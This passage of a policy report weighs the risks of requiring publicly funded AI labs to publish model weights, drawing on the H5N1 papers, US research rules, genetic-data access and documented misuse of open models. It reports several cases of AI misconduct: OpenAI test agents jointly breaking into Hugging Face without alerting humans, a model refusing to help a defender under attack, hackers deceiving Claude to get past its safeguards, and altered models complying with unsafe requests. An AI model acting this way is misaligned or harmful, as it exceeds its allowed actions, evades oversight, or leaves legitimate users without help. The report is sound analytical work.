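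The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers before publication. In 2005 the board had reviewed work on the 1918 pandemic flu virus and recommended open publication. This time it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department passed this advice to the authors and editors in December 2011. The recommendations were non-binding, according to official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

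The editors were willing to consider the cuts if researchers and health officials with a real need could still get the full details, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). There was no system for giving them this access, so the government began trying to design one.

The World Health Organization (WHO) worried instead about a framework its member states had just adopted, under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and recipients share the benefits. Supporters of openness conditions understand reciprocity in much the same way. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their samples through WHO's network before the framework existed, but WHO still warned that the research must not undermine it. Countries that had supplied viruses could reasonably object if the results stayed in America.

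In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on the most contentious experiments, and the NIH and other US agencies agreed to observe it. The next month WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to read the full and edited papers under tight security. They couldn't find a workable way to settle who should see the missing details, who would control access, and how to keep the details confidential once they were shared around the world. They also thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details, because the methods weren't new. The group concluded that editing the papers wasn't viable, though it thought a restricted channel might be useful in future.

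The US board met again in late March to consider the revised papers, new data and a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further clarification. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term and would help officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse and that its health benefits were unlikely to arrive soon. Both sides saw a "critical need" for a channel to share sensitive results with selected people.

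In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins accepted the majority's advice. The journals published both papers in full in May and June, as Medical News Today reported. The researchers continued their research pause until January 2013, about ten months longer than they had planned.

It is unclear how much the missing channel contributed to the reversal. The board's stated reasons mostly concerned the revised papers and their usefulness to public health, while the Geneva group relied heavily on the practical difficulties. But the government had told the board before the vote that no channel was ready, so withholding the details would have kept them from the health officials they were meant to help.

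### Why the government could only ask

A Cold War directive, NSDD-189, had limited the US government's power to restrict such papers. Officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the problem. The White House directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), therefore kept the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary work or industrial development.

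Under the directive, the government can control such research for national security reasons only by classifying it or applying restrictions in laws passed by Congress. The funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before awarding a grant, and review its grants periodically afterwards. In *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* (2001), written weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the national security adviser confirmed that the policy would remain in effect.

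Classification would have been a poor tool for the bird flu papers. Only people with security clearance may read classified work, which would have excluded many of the foreign health officials who needed the findings. American classification rules also wouldn't have bound Fouchier, who worked in Rotterdam. The Dutch government held its own review and required him to obtain an export licence before he sent the revised paper to *Science*. It granted the licence, but a state can use export law in this way to restrict a paper it hasn't classified.

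Researchers can also accept restrictions voluntarily, but Virginia Tech's *Guidance on Fundamental Research* explains that university work no longer counts as fundamental research if the university accepts certain limits on publishing it. The work is then more likely to fall under export controls, so universities have good reason to refuse such limits.

NSDD-189 matters for the wording of a safety exception in an American AI programme. The directive probably protects a university group that trains a model in order to publish its findings, though nobody wrote it with model weights in mind. It doesn't protect industrial development, which probably includes a company training a model to sell. Letting the university group withhold its weights imposes no restriction on it, but requiring it to do so might conflict with the directive, unless the group had agreed to the requirement at the start or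 a statute imposed it.

### Moving the decision to the start

The board first saw the bird flu papers after the government had paid for the experiments and the researchers had written up the results. It had long argued for looking for such problems early in a project. The US government adopted this approach in March 2012 for dual-use research of concern, meaning life sciences research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

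Under the new policy, agencies checked their projects for work that involved any of 15 listed agents and any of seven kinds of experiment. For risky projects, the agency and the researchers would agree on a plan, which could cover how and when to communicate the results. If the plan couldn't reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask for voluntary cuts to a paper, classify the work or stop paying for it.

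The government added to these rules several times. In October 2014 it paused funding for some experiments on flu and two other viruses. The pause covered 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025). In 2017 the health department introduced a special review for proposals that might make pathogens more likely to cause a pandemic, and funding could resume.

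The NIH had referred only four projects to the special review by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the department refused to fund the fourth. There may have been so few because the review was working well, since scientists had a reason to drop dangerous plans before referral. But the NIH, which wanted to fund the research, also decided which projects to refer, so it may have missed some. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the department published little about its decisions. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) had already criticised the policy as unclear about how the department reviewed proposals, and the department hadn't carried out the report's recommendations by December 2025.

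The government drew up broader rules in 2024, but they never properly took effect. They were due to start on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The NIH suspended funding for the affected projects. The replacement arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late.

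*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is much stricter than earlier rules. It bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. Applicants must state in writing whether their work might qualify. A single review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, examines borderline proposals and should normally give its advice within 90 days. Researchers whose funded work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. If they don't, they can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

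Under the July policy, researchers on borderline projects must also plan how to manage information, for example by alerting journal publishers before submitting a paper. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the earlier suspension of funding stays in place until the new system is ready. It is too early to judge how well the new system works.

Purely computational research falls outside the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in biology without banning its use in hazardous projects. A federally funded laboratory could therefore train a model that designs biological agents without breaching the ban, but the policy would apply if the laboratory made one of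 those agents.

### As open as possible, as closed as necessary

The European Union allows for risk in the sharing rule itself. Horizon Europe requires grantees to keep their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Grantees may close some or all of their data to protect privacy, security, trade secrets or other legitimate interests. They explain their reasons in a data management plan, which is normally due within six months of the start of a project, and update it as the work changes.

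The grant terms let grantees keep data closed without a special waiver. Projects that raise security issues also go through a separate check before the Commission signs the grant.

This rule is weak because "necessary" has no fixed meaning and the grantee is the first to interpret it. A company could describe a commercially awkward release as a security problem, and a busy official might not have the expertise to disagree. A careless group could also leave dangerous data open, because the rule more clearly allows data to be withheld than requires it. If an AI contract used the same wording, a worried laboratory could use it to defend withholding its weights, but a reckless one could still publish them.

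### Genetic data behind a gate

The NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds genetic and health data from many studies, combines compulsory sharing with restricted access. The NIH expects researchers who produce large human genetic datasets with its money to submit them so that other scientists can use them, but it doesn't put data about individual people on the open web.

A senior researcher applies for access together with an official who can make commitments for the university or company. The applicant describes the project and lists the collaborators who will use the data. A committee of NIH staff checks whether the project fits what the participants agreed to. Someone who volunteered for a diabetes study may have consented only to research on diabetes. Access usually lasts a year, after which the researcher must renew it or close the project.

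Users sign an agreement not to share the data, or anything derived from them, with anyone outside the approved request without the NIH's written permission. They must destroy the data when the project ends. Since January 2025 they have also had to meet a federal computer security standard, according to the University of Delaware's *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025).

The system depends heavily on users keeping their promises, because approved researchers can download the data to their own institutions. In 2022 Cleveland State University dismissed a tenured professor after the NIH found that he had broken the terms of his approval by using controlled data for research on race and intelligence. The NIH could cut off his access but couldn't withdraw the papers he had already published.

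The NIH has also changed its mind about which data to restrict. It used to publish summary figures from genetic studies, until geneticists showed in 2008 that someone with a person's DNA profile could use such figures to tell whether that person had taken part. The NIH took the figures off its public site, then made most of them public again in 2018 after deciding that the risk was low. Being able to revise these decisions is valuable, but it can't undo a release, because the NIH couldn't retrieve the copies that people had downloaded before 2008.

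Controls on genetic data may soon become more uniform. In December 2025 the NIH proposed common rules on which human data need controlled access. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the draft would let researchers share the listed types of data openly only if the law required it, or if participants' consent allowed it and the researchers' institution judged the risk to be very low.

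### Terms that forbid sharing a model

The NIH restricts, rather than requires, the sharing of models trained on its controlled genetic data. In March 2025 it told researchers, in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), that it counts generative models, including their weights, as derivatives of the data. Approved users may continue training such models if the NIH has approved that use, but they may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users. They can't keep the model when the project closes, though they may ask to renew an expiring project to continue using it.

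The NIH is concerned that a model might reveal the data it was trained on. Its current terms are temporary until it issues fuller guidance. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), the NIH asked for ways to prevent leaks while still encouraging people to develop and share the tools.

Suppose a university group wins a million GPU-hours by promising to publish its weights, then trains a generative model on dbGaP data. Publishing the weights would break its agreement with the NIH, but withholding them would break its contract for the computing time. The NIH's terms also have drawbacks, since another hospital couldn't use the model without becoming an approved collaborator, and the group would have to delete it when the project ends. A computing programme can avoid this conflict by asking applicants at the start which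 data they will use and on what terms.

The NIH notice is a precedent for restricting model weights through terms of access, but it is much weaker evidence of how funders would treat dangerous capabilities. The NIH is protecting the people in the data, and its reasoning would apply equally to a harmless model that had memorised a patient's genome. A model trained entirely on public text could be far more dangerous without containing anyone's private data.

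### What an AI funder could copy

The clearest lesson from the bird flu case is to settle the rules before the work starts. When Fouchier and Kawaoka submitted their papers, nobody had agreed what would happen if the results were dangerous, so the government had to improvise in public. A computing contract could specify in advance which tests the laboratory will run, which results would stop publication, and what the laboratory must provide if it doesn't release the model weights.

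Deciding everything in advance is harder for AI than for biology, though. Reviewers can see from a proposal which virus a scientist wants to study, but they can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. So an AI funder would also need something like the 24-hour notice in the July 2026 policy, and a new decision once the test results are in.

The contract should also say who makes that decision. The laboratory knows its model best, but may want to keep the weights for commercial reasons or publish them for prestige. The funder may be reluctant to admit that it paid for something dangerous. A separate panel avoids some of these conflicts, but even independent experts disagree, as the 12 to 6 vote showed. The contract therefore needs to say what happens if the panel is split. Nobody can reverse publication, whereas a laboratory that withholds the weights can publish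 them later.

Such a panel could usefully start with the questions in the biosecurity board's November 2012 report: how much harm the research could cause, how soon, whether good defences exist, and how much more information, skill and equipment someone would need to misuse it. Someone with a model's published weights would often need little more. The panel would also have to work quickly, because if a model stays useful for eighteen months, a 90-day review takes up a sixth of that time.

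A restricted channel has to exist before anyone needs it. The government couldn't build one for two papers in a few months, while the NIH already had the staff, forms and computer systems to handle thousands of requests for genetic data. AI models suit such a channel better than papers do in one respect. Someone who has read the withheld details of an experiment can pass them on, but a researcher with structured access to a model never holds the weights and so can't share them. Somebody still has to pay for the machines and decide who may use them. If a contract offers restricted access without saying who will do this, the laboratory has much the same problem that the journal editors had in 2011.

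## What harm has followed open releases?

The reviewers of the bird flu papers had to guess what someone might do with them, but there is already a record of AI misuse, because people have been downloading capable models since at least 2022. The record is patchy, and people often blame open models for cases that have little to do with openness. A case counts as harm from an open release only if the offender used downloaded weights and couldn't have done the same thing just as easily with a company-hosted model. In many well-known cases, investigators haven't established which model the offender used.

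### Sexual images

The evidence against open models is strongest for sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds sexual images of children and gets them taken down. It identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would be nearly three times that of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender, and the IWF says some of the children were under two.

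These numbers cover only still images, and the IWF says that video is growing too, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The numbers also depend on how hard the analysts look, but reports from children are rising too. A service that lets children report sexual images of themselves has received 420 reports this year of pictures that the children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

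An AI-generated image of child sexual abuse seldom shows which model made it, so the link to open models rests on other evidence. When the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) first studied such images in 2023, it found offenders on a dark-web forum using open image models on their own computers, where no company could see their requests.

The link is more direct for deepfakes of adults, because the people who make the tools publish them. Someone who wants pictures of a particular woman can use a variant of an open image model already adapted to reproduce her face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 of these variants that anyone could download. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and about 96% of them targeted women. Downloads don't measure how many pictures people made, and one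 person may download many variants, but the figures do show large demand for tools built from published weights.

For a few weeks around the start of 2026, a hosted model served as well as an open one for making sexualised pictures of real people. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had it produce them from photographs of those people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry.

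So hosting a model doesn't prevent this abuse if the company is careless, but the company can stop it once bad publicity pushes it to act. Nobody can do that for variants that people have already downloaded. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025, which made new ones harder to find but didn't remove the copies people already had. British law now also forbids adapting a model to make sexual images of children, or distributing such a model, which gives police grounds to act when they seize a computer.

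Offenders can do all of this with an image model from 2023 that runs on a home computer, so the harm will continue whatever anyone decides about the next release. A new open model would add to the harm only if it made offending easier, as a good open video model might.

### Variants with the safeguards removed

People also publish versions of text models altered to stop them refusing requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 collections of these models' files on public sites and tested 20 of the altered models on unsafe requests, such as those for criminal instructions or election disinformation. The altered models complied with about 80% of the requests on average, compared with about 19% for unaltered models.

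That shows how easily someone can get a compliant model, but it doesn't measure harm. Many people want one for writing violent fiction or doing legitimate security work, or because they are tired of refusals. A small model may also comply with a request but give instructions that don't work.

The top 5% of publishers account for more than 60% of the downloads. The big hosting sites could therefore remove much of the supply by acting against a few accounts, though the files would turn up elsewhere.

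Some open models can be misused with little or no alteration. When the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those companies can fix the weaknesses for every user at once.

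### Llama and the Chinese army

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had built ChatBIT, a military chatbot, from an early version of Meta's Llama, whose licence forbade military use. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions.

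The researchers identified the model they had used as Llama in their own paper. Meta called the use unauthorised and said that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

An army would be reluctant to send its data to an American company's servers, so published weights suited these researchers better than a hosted model would have. But they could also have started from a Chinese open-weight model, and Chinese models have since overtaken Llama. The case matters mainly as evidence about licences, because the clause against military use let Meta object but did nothing more.

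### Fraud

WormGPT, a chatbot that a seller advertised on a criminal forum in 2023, is the usual example of an open model used for fraud. The seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that EleutherAI had released two years earlier. When the security firm SlashNext tested WormGPT, it wrote a persuasive email of the kind that tricks employees into paying false invoices.

Two years later the security firm Cato Networks looked at newer chatbots sold under the same name. One used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and another passed its customers' requests to Grok, a model hosted by xAI. A hosted model therefore worked for at least one seller, probably because fraudulent invoices look much like real ones and are hard to filter. There is no good count of how much fraud involves open or hosted models. Published weights probably add less to fraud than to other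 harms, since every leading model can write a polite email.

### Hacking

Reports of hacking have grown much more serious in 2026. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, says that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. The groups favour DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, which TeamT5's chief analyst calls "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The firm has obtained scripts and logs that show DeepSeek being used at several stages of these attacks, although researchers couldn't always identify the model.

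Twice as many attacks doesn't necessarily mean twice as much damage, and some of the increase might have happened without AI. Still, this is the best evidence that open models have helped hackers at scale, though it doesn't establish whether the hackers were using the weights.

DeepSeek also runs its model as a service. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could check how one hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, used it because his AI agent accidentally exposed his files to the internet. (An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions.) He had connected an agent to DeepSeek's own servers, so he could have done the same if DeepSeek had never published its weights. He relied on a company that hosted a permissive model and didn't stop him.

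He tried to break into more than 460 targets, some with the agent and some by hand. The agent chose its own targets and compromised none of them, because ordinary login requirements or settings stopped it. Working by hand, he took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. He had also set up OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it linked to him before Unit 42 got in touch.

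This case involved one man, and the state groups that TeamT5 follows may work differently. But it is a reason not to treat every attack involving DeepSeek as a consequence of open weights.

Dream, an Israeli firm, analysed an early July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government but couldn't identify the model used. According to Kang Lee's *Dark models* (2026), up to eight agents worked for four days, mapping 21 government systems, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers had built their tool from two open-source programs for running agents. Lee argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace because their developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report misuse.

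### What happens when the model is hosted

The best-documented AI-assisted espionage campaign used a closed model. In September 2025, hackers who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into several, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by deceiving it about the purpose of the work.

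Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service too late to prevent the break-ins, but it closed the accounts and warned the targets. The campaign ended, and the public learned what kinds of organisation the hackers had targeted, how much of the work the AI had done and which model they had used, whereas nobody could name the model in the Taiwan case.

Monitoring by the host doesn't catch all misuse. TeamT5 says that another group used Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. Another security firm, CyCraft, found that a small company selling hacking tools had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Researchers learned this from thousands of the company's screenshots on a public shared drive.

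Companies that host closed models keep records, so misuse of those models is more likely to be discovered and linked to a named model. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine leaves no record with any company. A simple count of known incidents will therefore make open models look safer than they are, while reports that don't separate DeepSeek's hosted service from its weights will make them look more dangerous than they are. It's hard to say which error is larger.

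Closed models also did harm in 2026 without any criminal's help. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to the Center for AI Safety, about 1,200 agents were in contact with each other, about 700 joined the attack, and none alerted a human. OpenAI had kept the agents' weights private, but that did not prevent the attack.

Hugging Face then defended itself with an open model, GLM-5.2, after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Refusing is a reasonable policy for a company that can't easily tell attackers from defenders, but here it left a defender without help while under attack. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks that systems like the one that protected the company could fend off millions of attacks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos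 considers this overstated, because attackers adapt in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point, since a specialist firm under attack benefits from a model that never refuses, but most potential victims have no staff who would know how to use one.

### How far open models lag behind

The marginal risk of an open release also depends on how far it trails the closed models, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index of ability. Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the gap over 2026 on its own index. In *The Epoch Brief*, its staff members Mantell and Stewart (2026) also reported the gap on a version of that index for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models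 on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on AISI's own hacking tasks.

| What was compared | Leading open-weight model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model, December 2026 (Raschka) | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | whichever led at the time | 4 months |
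| Hacking, October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 4 to 7 months |

The gaps vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of scores on 17 tests, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers train on material that resembles the public questions, which would inflate their models' scores. Some of Epoch AI's hacking scores also come from only a few tests. All of these methods leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the gap to the strongest model in existence is larger.

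In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines and 32 steps from entry to goal. It thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The network had no defenders, so success on it wouldn't guarantee success against a well-protected company. In AISI's earlier tests of models from 2025, the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months, so it seems to be narrowing.

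CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A model that lags behind the best can still be useful to criminals, partly because price matters to them too. On the short tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A group that sends agents against thousands of poorly defended systems may well prefer the cheaper model. But researchers told Bloomberg in August that they had yet to see an incident with Kimi K3, a stronger open model than DeepSeek's, and they believe it is too expensive for hackers to run.

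GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, has since done better than GLM-5.2. It completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, which hadn't seen an openly available model do as well (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI tested the same model on security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026). GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

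### Did anything change when a strong hacking model came out?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model so good at finding security flaws that the company let only selected organisations use it. Several commentators warned of disaster if criminals got hold of anything like it. About five months later, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. That release comes close to testing the prediction, because GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, a little below Mythos Preview's 165.

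Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes in favour of open models, saw little public evidence a month after the release that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with more incidents but no sudden collapse.

A run of serious flaws in widely used software followed, in what people soon called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for a period that will be expensive and turbulent, though he thinks it suits people who, like him, already expected difficulties. He also argues that a flaw is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a prepared website.

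Lambert's evidence is good against the prediction of immediate disaster, but much weaker against the claim that open models do harm. A month is a short time, and a careful intruder may stay hidden for longer. Defenders had also been using Mythos and other strong closed models to find and fix flaws for five months before GLM-5.3 came out. If this lag between closed and open releases kept the damage down, the quiet September of 2026 is evidence for keeping a lag, and it can't show what would have happened had the weights come out in April.

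(The flaws of October don't settle much either. People with closed models were finding large numbers of them too, and nobody has shown that open weights were behind most of the attacks.)

### What Moonshot took out

A developer can try to make an open model less dangerous before releasing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81% on a hacking test and would otherwise have scored 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026).

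The model now succeeds 81% of the time, down from 90.5%, so it fails about twice as often. But its predecessor succeeded only 33% of the time. Moonshot's general improvements had raised the score by 57.5 points, and the removal reversed about a sixth of that gain. Hacking is largely programming and patient reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Removal may work better in a field such as virology, where an attacker needs particular facts that a model can't easily reason out.

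Moonshot still deserves some credit, since nobody obliged it to make this change and it lost little by it. It published the weights on 4 November, and by Raschka's measure the model leads all other open models in general ability. That is useful to know when a developer says caution would make its model uncompetitive.

### Biology

The most useful evidence on biological weapons is an experiment by Hong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to do tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

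The result is only partly reassuring, because so few people in either group finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. When the researchers combined the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at one, with a range from a somewhat lower chance to more than double. The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have laboratory skills.

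The trial by Hong and colleagues is also dated. Open models trail closed ones by three to six months, so the best open models of late 2026 are well ahead of the closed models it tested. The trial is fair evidence that publishing a model from the middle of 2025 wouldn't have helped a novice much, but showing the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro would require a new trial.

### Models built under an openness condition

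The open models that investigators have named in these cases came from Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all chose to release the weights. No state had required them to do so in return for computing time.

GPT-J comes closest to being an exception. EleutherAI trained it on free computing time from a Google programme for researchers, which expected recipients to share their research in some form. But Google is a private company, and a paper or blog post would have met that expectation. EleutherAI had set out to publish models anyway, so Google's terms probably made no difference to what the seller of WormGPT could get.

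The record so far would look much the same whether openness conditions had done no harm or a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals used downloaded models in 200 serious incidents last year, that investigators named the model in a tenth of them, and that models built under openness conditions were behind 1% of the incidents. Two incidents would then have involved such a model, and the expected number publicly known would be 0.2, so the public would most likely have heard of none.

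The 1% is probably too high. The programmes are young and have produced few models. Hackers have little obvious reason to choose Tilde's 30-billion-parameter model for Baltic and Slavic languages when they can use DeepSeek very cheaply, and EUROPA won't release its model until 2027. A clean record for weak, little-used models is almost no evidence that a strong one would be safe.

Absence of evidence counts for more when the harm would be impossible to miss. People have downloaded open models millions of times, and if one of those models had let an amateur shut down a national power grid, everyone would know about the blackout, even if investigators took a year to identify the model. The record so far therefore supports the view that models up to about the level of GLM-5.3 haven't made catastrophes easy. We can conclude very little from it about harms that victims hide, don't notice or can't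 trace to a particular model, which include most of the hacking and fraud that open weights might make easier.

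## How much risk does the condition itself add?

The risk an openness condition adds depends on what the developer would have done without it and what criminals could have used instead. The companies whose open models criminals are known to have used all chose to publish the weights, so a condition would have added nothing to the harm in those cases.

The condition adds no risk if the developer would have published anyway, as EleutherAI did with GPT-J, and little if people can already download an equally capable model. The danger arises when a developer would have kept its weights private and its model does something harmful better than any other open model. This has probably been rare so far, but a laboratory accepts the condition before it trains the model, when nobody can tell whether this will happen.

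### A worked example

Suppose a state is deciding whether to attach a rigid condition, one with no safety exception, to its million GPU-hours. Let B be the public value of having the weights, q the chance that the finished model turns out to be dangerous, H the harm people would do with a dangerous model, and s the share of that harm they would do anyway with another model. Publishing then adds an expected harm of q(1 − s)H. If the laboratory would otherwise have kept its weights private, the condition is worth attaching when B is larger than this.

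Suppose, for illustration, that B = 100, H = 5,000 and s = 0.5. If the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 50, and the condition leaves the public 50 better off. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is 250 and the public is 150 worse off. The condition breaks even at 4%.

### Losing the option to wait

When the laboratory signs the contract, it can only guess q, the probability that the model will be unsafe to release. Six weeks later it has a model it can test. If the tests were perfect, the laboratory could publish the model only if it was safe, which at q = 10% would be worth 90 on average. The rigid condition, which requires publication either way, is worth −150. The right to decide after testing is therefore worth 240 in this example, more than twice the value of a safe release.

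Tests miss some dangers, and others appear only after release, when users fine-tune the model or connect it to better tools. This makes the ability to wait more valuable, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still react to what it learns later.

The simple formula also makes the condition look better than it is, because it assumes that the laboratory would otherwise have kept every model private. Many developers publish models when they think it's safe. Suppose that, without the condition, a careful laboratory would publish 70% of its safe models and 20% of its dangerous ones, because its tests usually catch the danger. At q = 2%, a rigid condition makes it publish the other 30% of the safe models and the other 80% of the dangerous ones. These extra releases bring the public 31 in benefits and 40 in harm. The condition therefore produces a net loss of 9, compared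 with a net gain of 50 when a company would have kept everything private for commercial reasons.

A rigid openness condition does the most damage when it binds developers who were already making sensible decisions about which models to release. A state can get some idea of an applicant's judgment from its record. If a university group has published nine models and held back one after bad test results, the condition would mostly affect the next model it wanted to hold back.

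### What an imperfect exception saves

Now add a safety exception that makes mistakes. It misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly withholds 10% of safe ones. Of 100 models at q = 10%, 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous. The exception lets out 81 of the safe ones and two of the dangerous ones. Per model, that is a benefit of 81 and a cost of 0.02 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 50, which leaves a balance of 31. (The two dangerous models would also be useful to honest people, which would add 2.)

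The rigid condition gave −150 with the same numbers, so even a mediocre exception greatly improves the result. The exception also raises the break-even chance of danger from 4% to about 15%. The rigid condition is better only if q is below about 0.5%, where wrongly withholding safe models does more harm than the exception prevents.

### Which numbers decide the result?

Changing one input at a time shows how fragile the rigid condition's gain of 50 is:

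| Change | Balance for a rigid condition |
| --- | --- |
| None (B = 100, H = 5,000, s = 0.5, q = 2%) | +50 |
| The model is more likely to be dangerous (q = 10%) | −150 |
| A similar open model already exists (s = 0.9) | +90 |
| The harm is ten times larger (H = 50,000) | −400 |
| Free accounts would already give the public most of the value (B = 30) | −20 |

Of these inputs, s is the easiest to estimate, because anyone can compare a finished model with the open ones available at the time. It also matters how soon an equal open model would appear. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, puts the gap between a new frontier capability and its open equivalent at six months. If a dangerous ability caused harm evenly over two years, and someone else published an equal model after six months, three quarters of the harm would have happened even without the first release.

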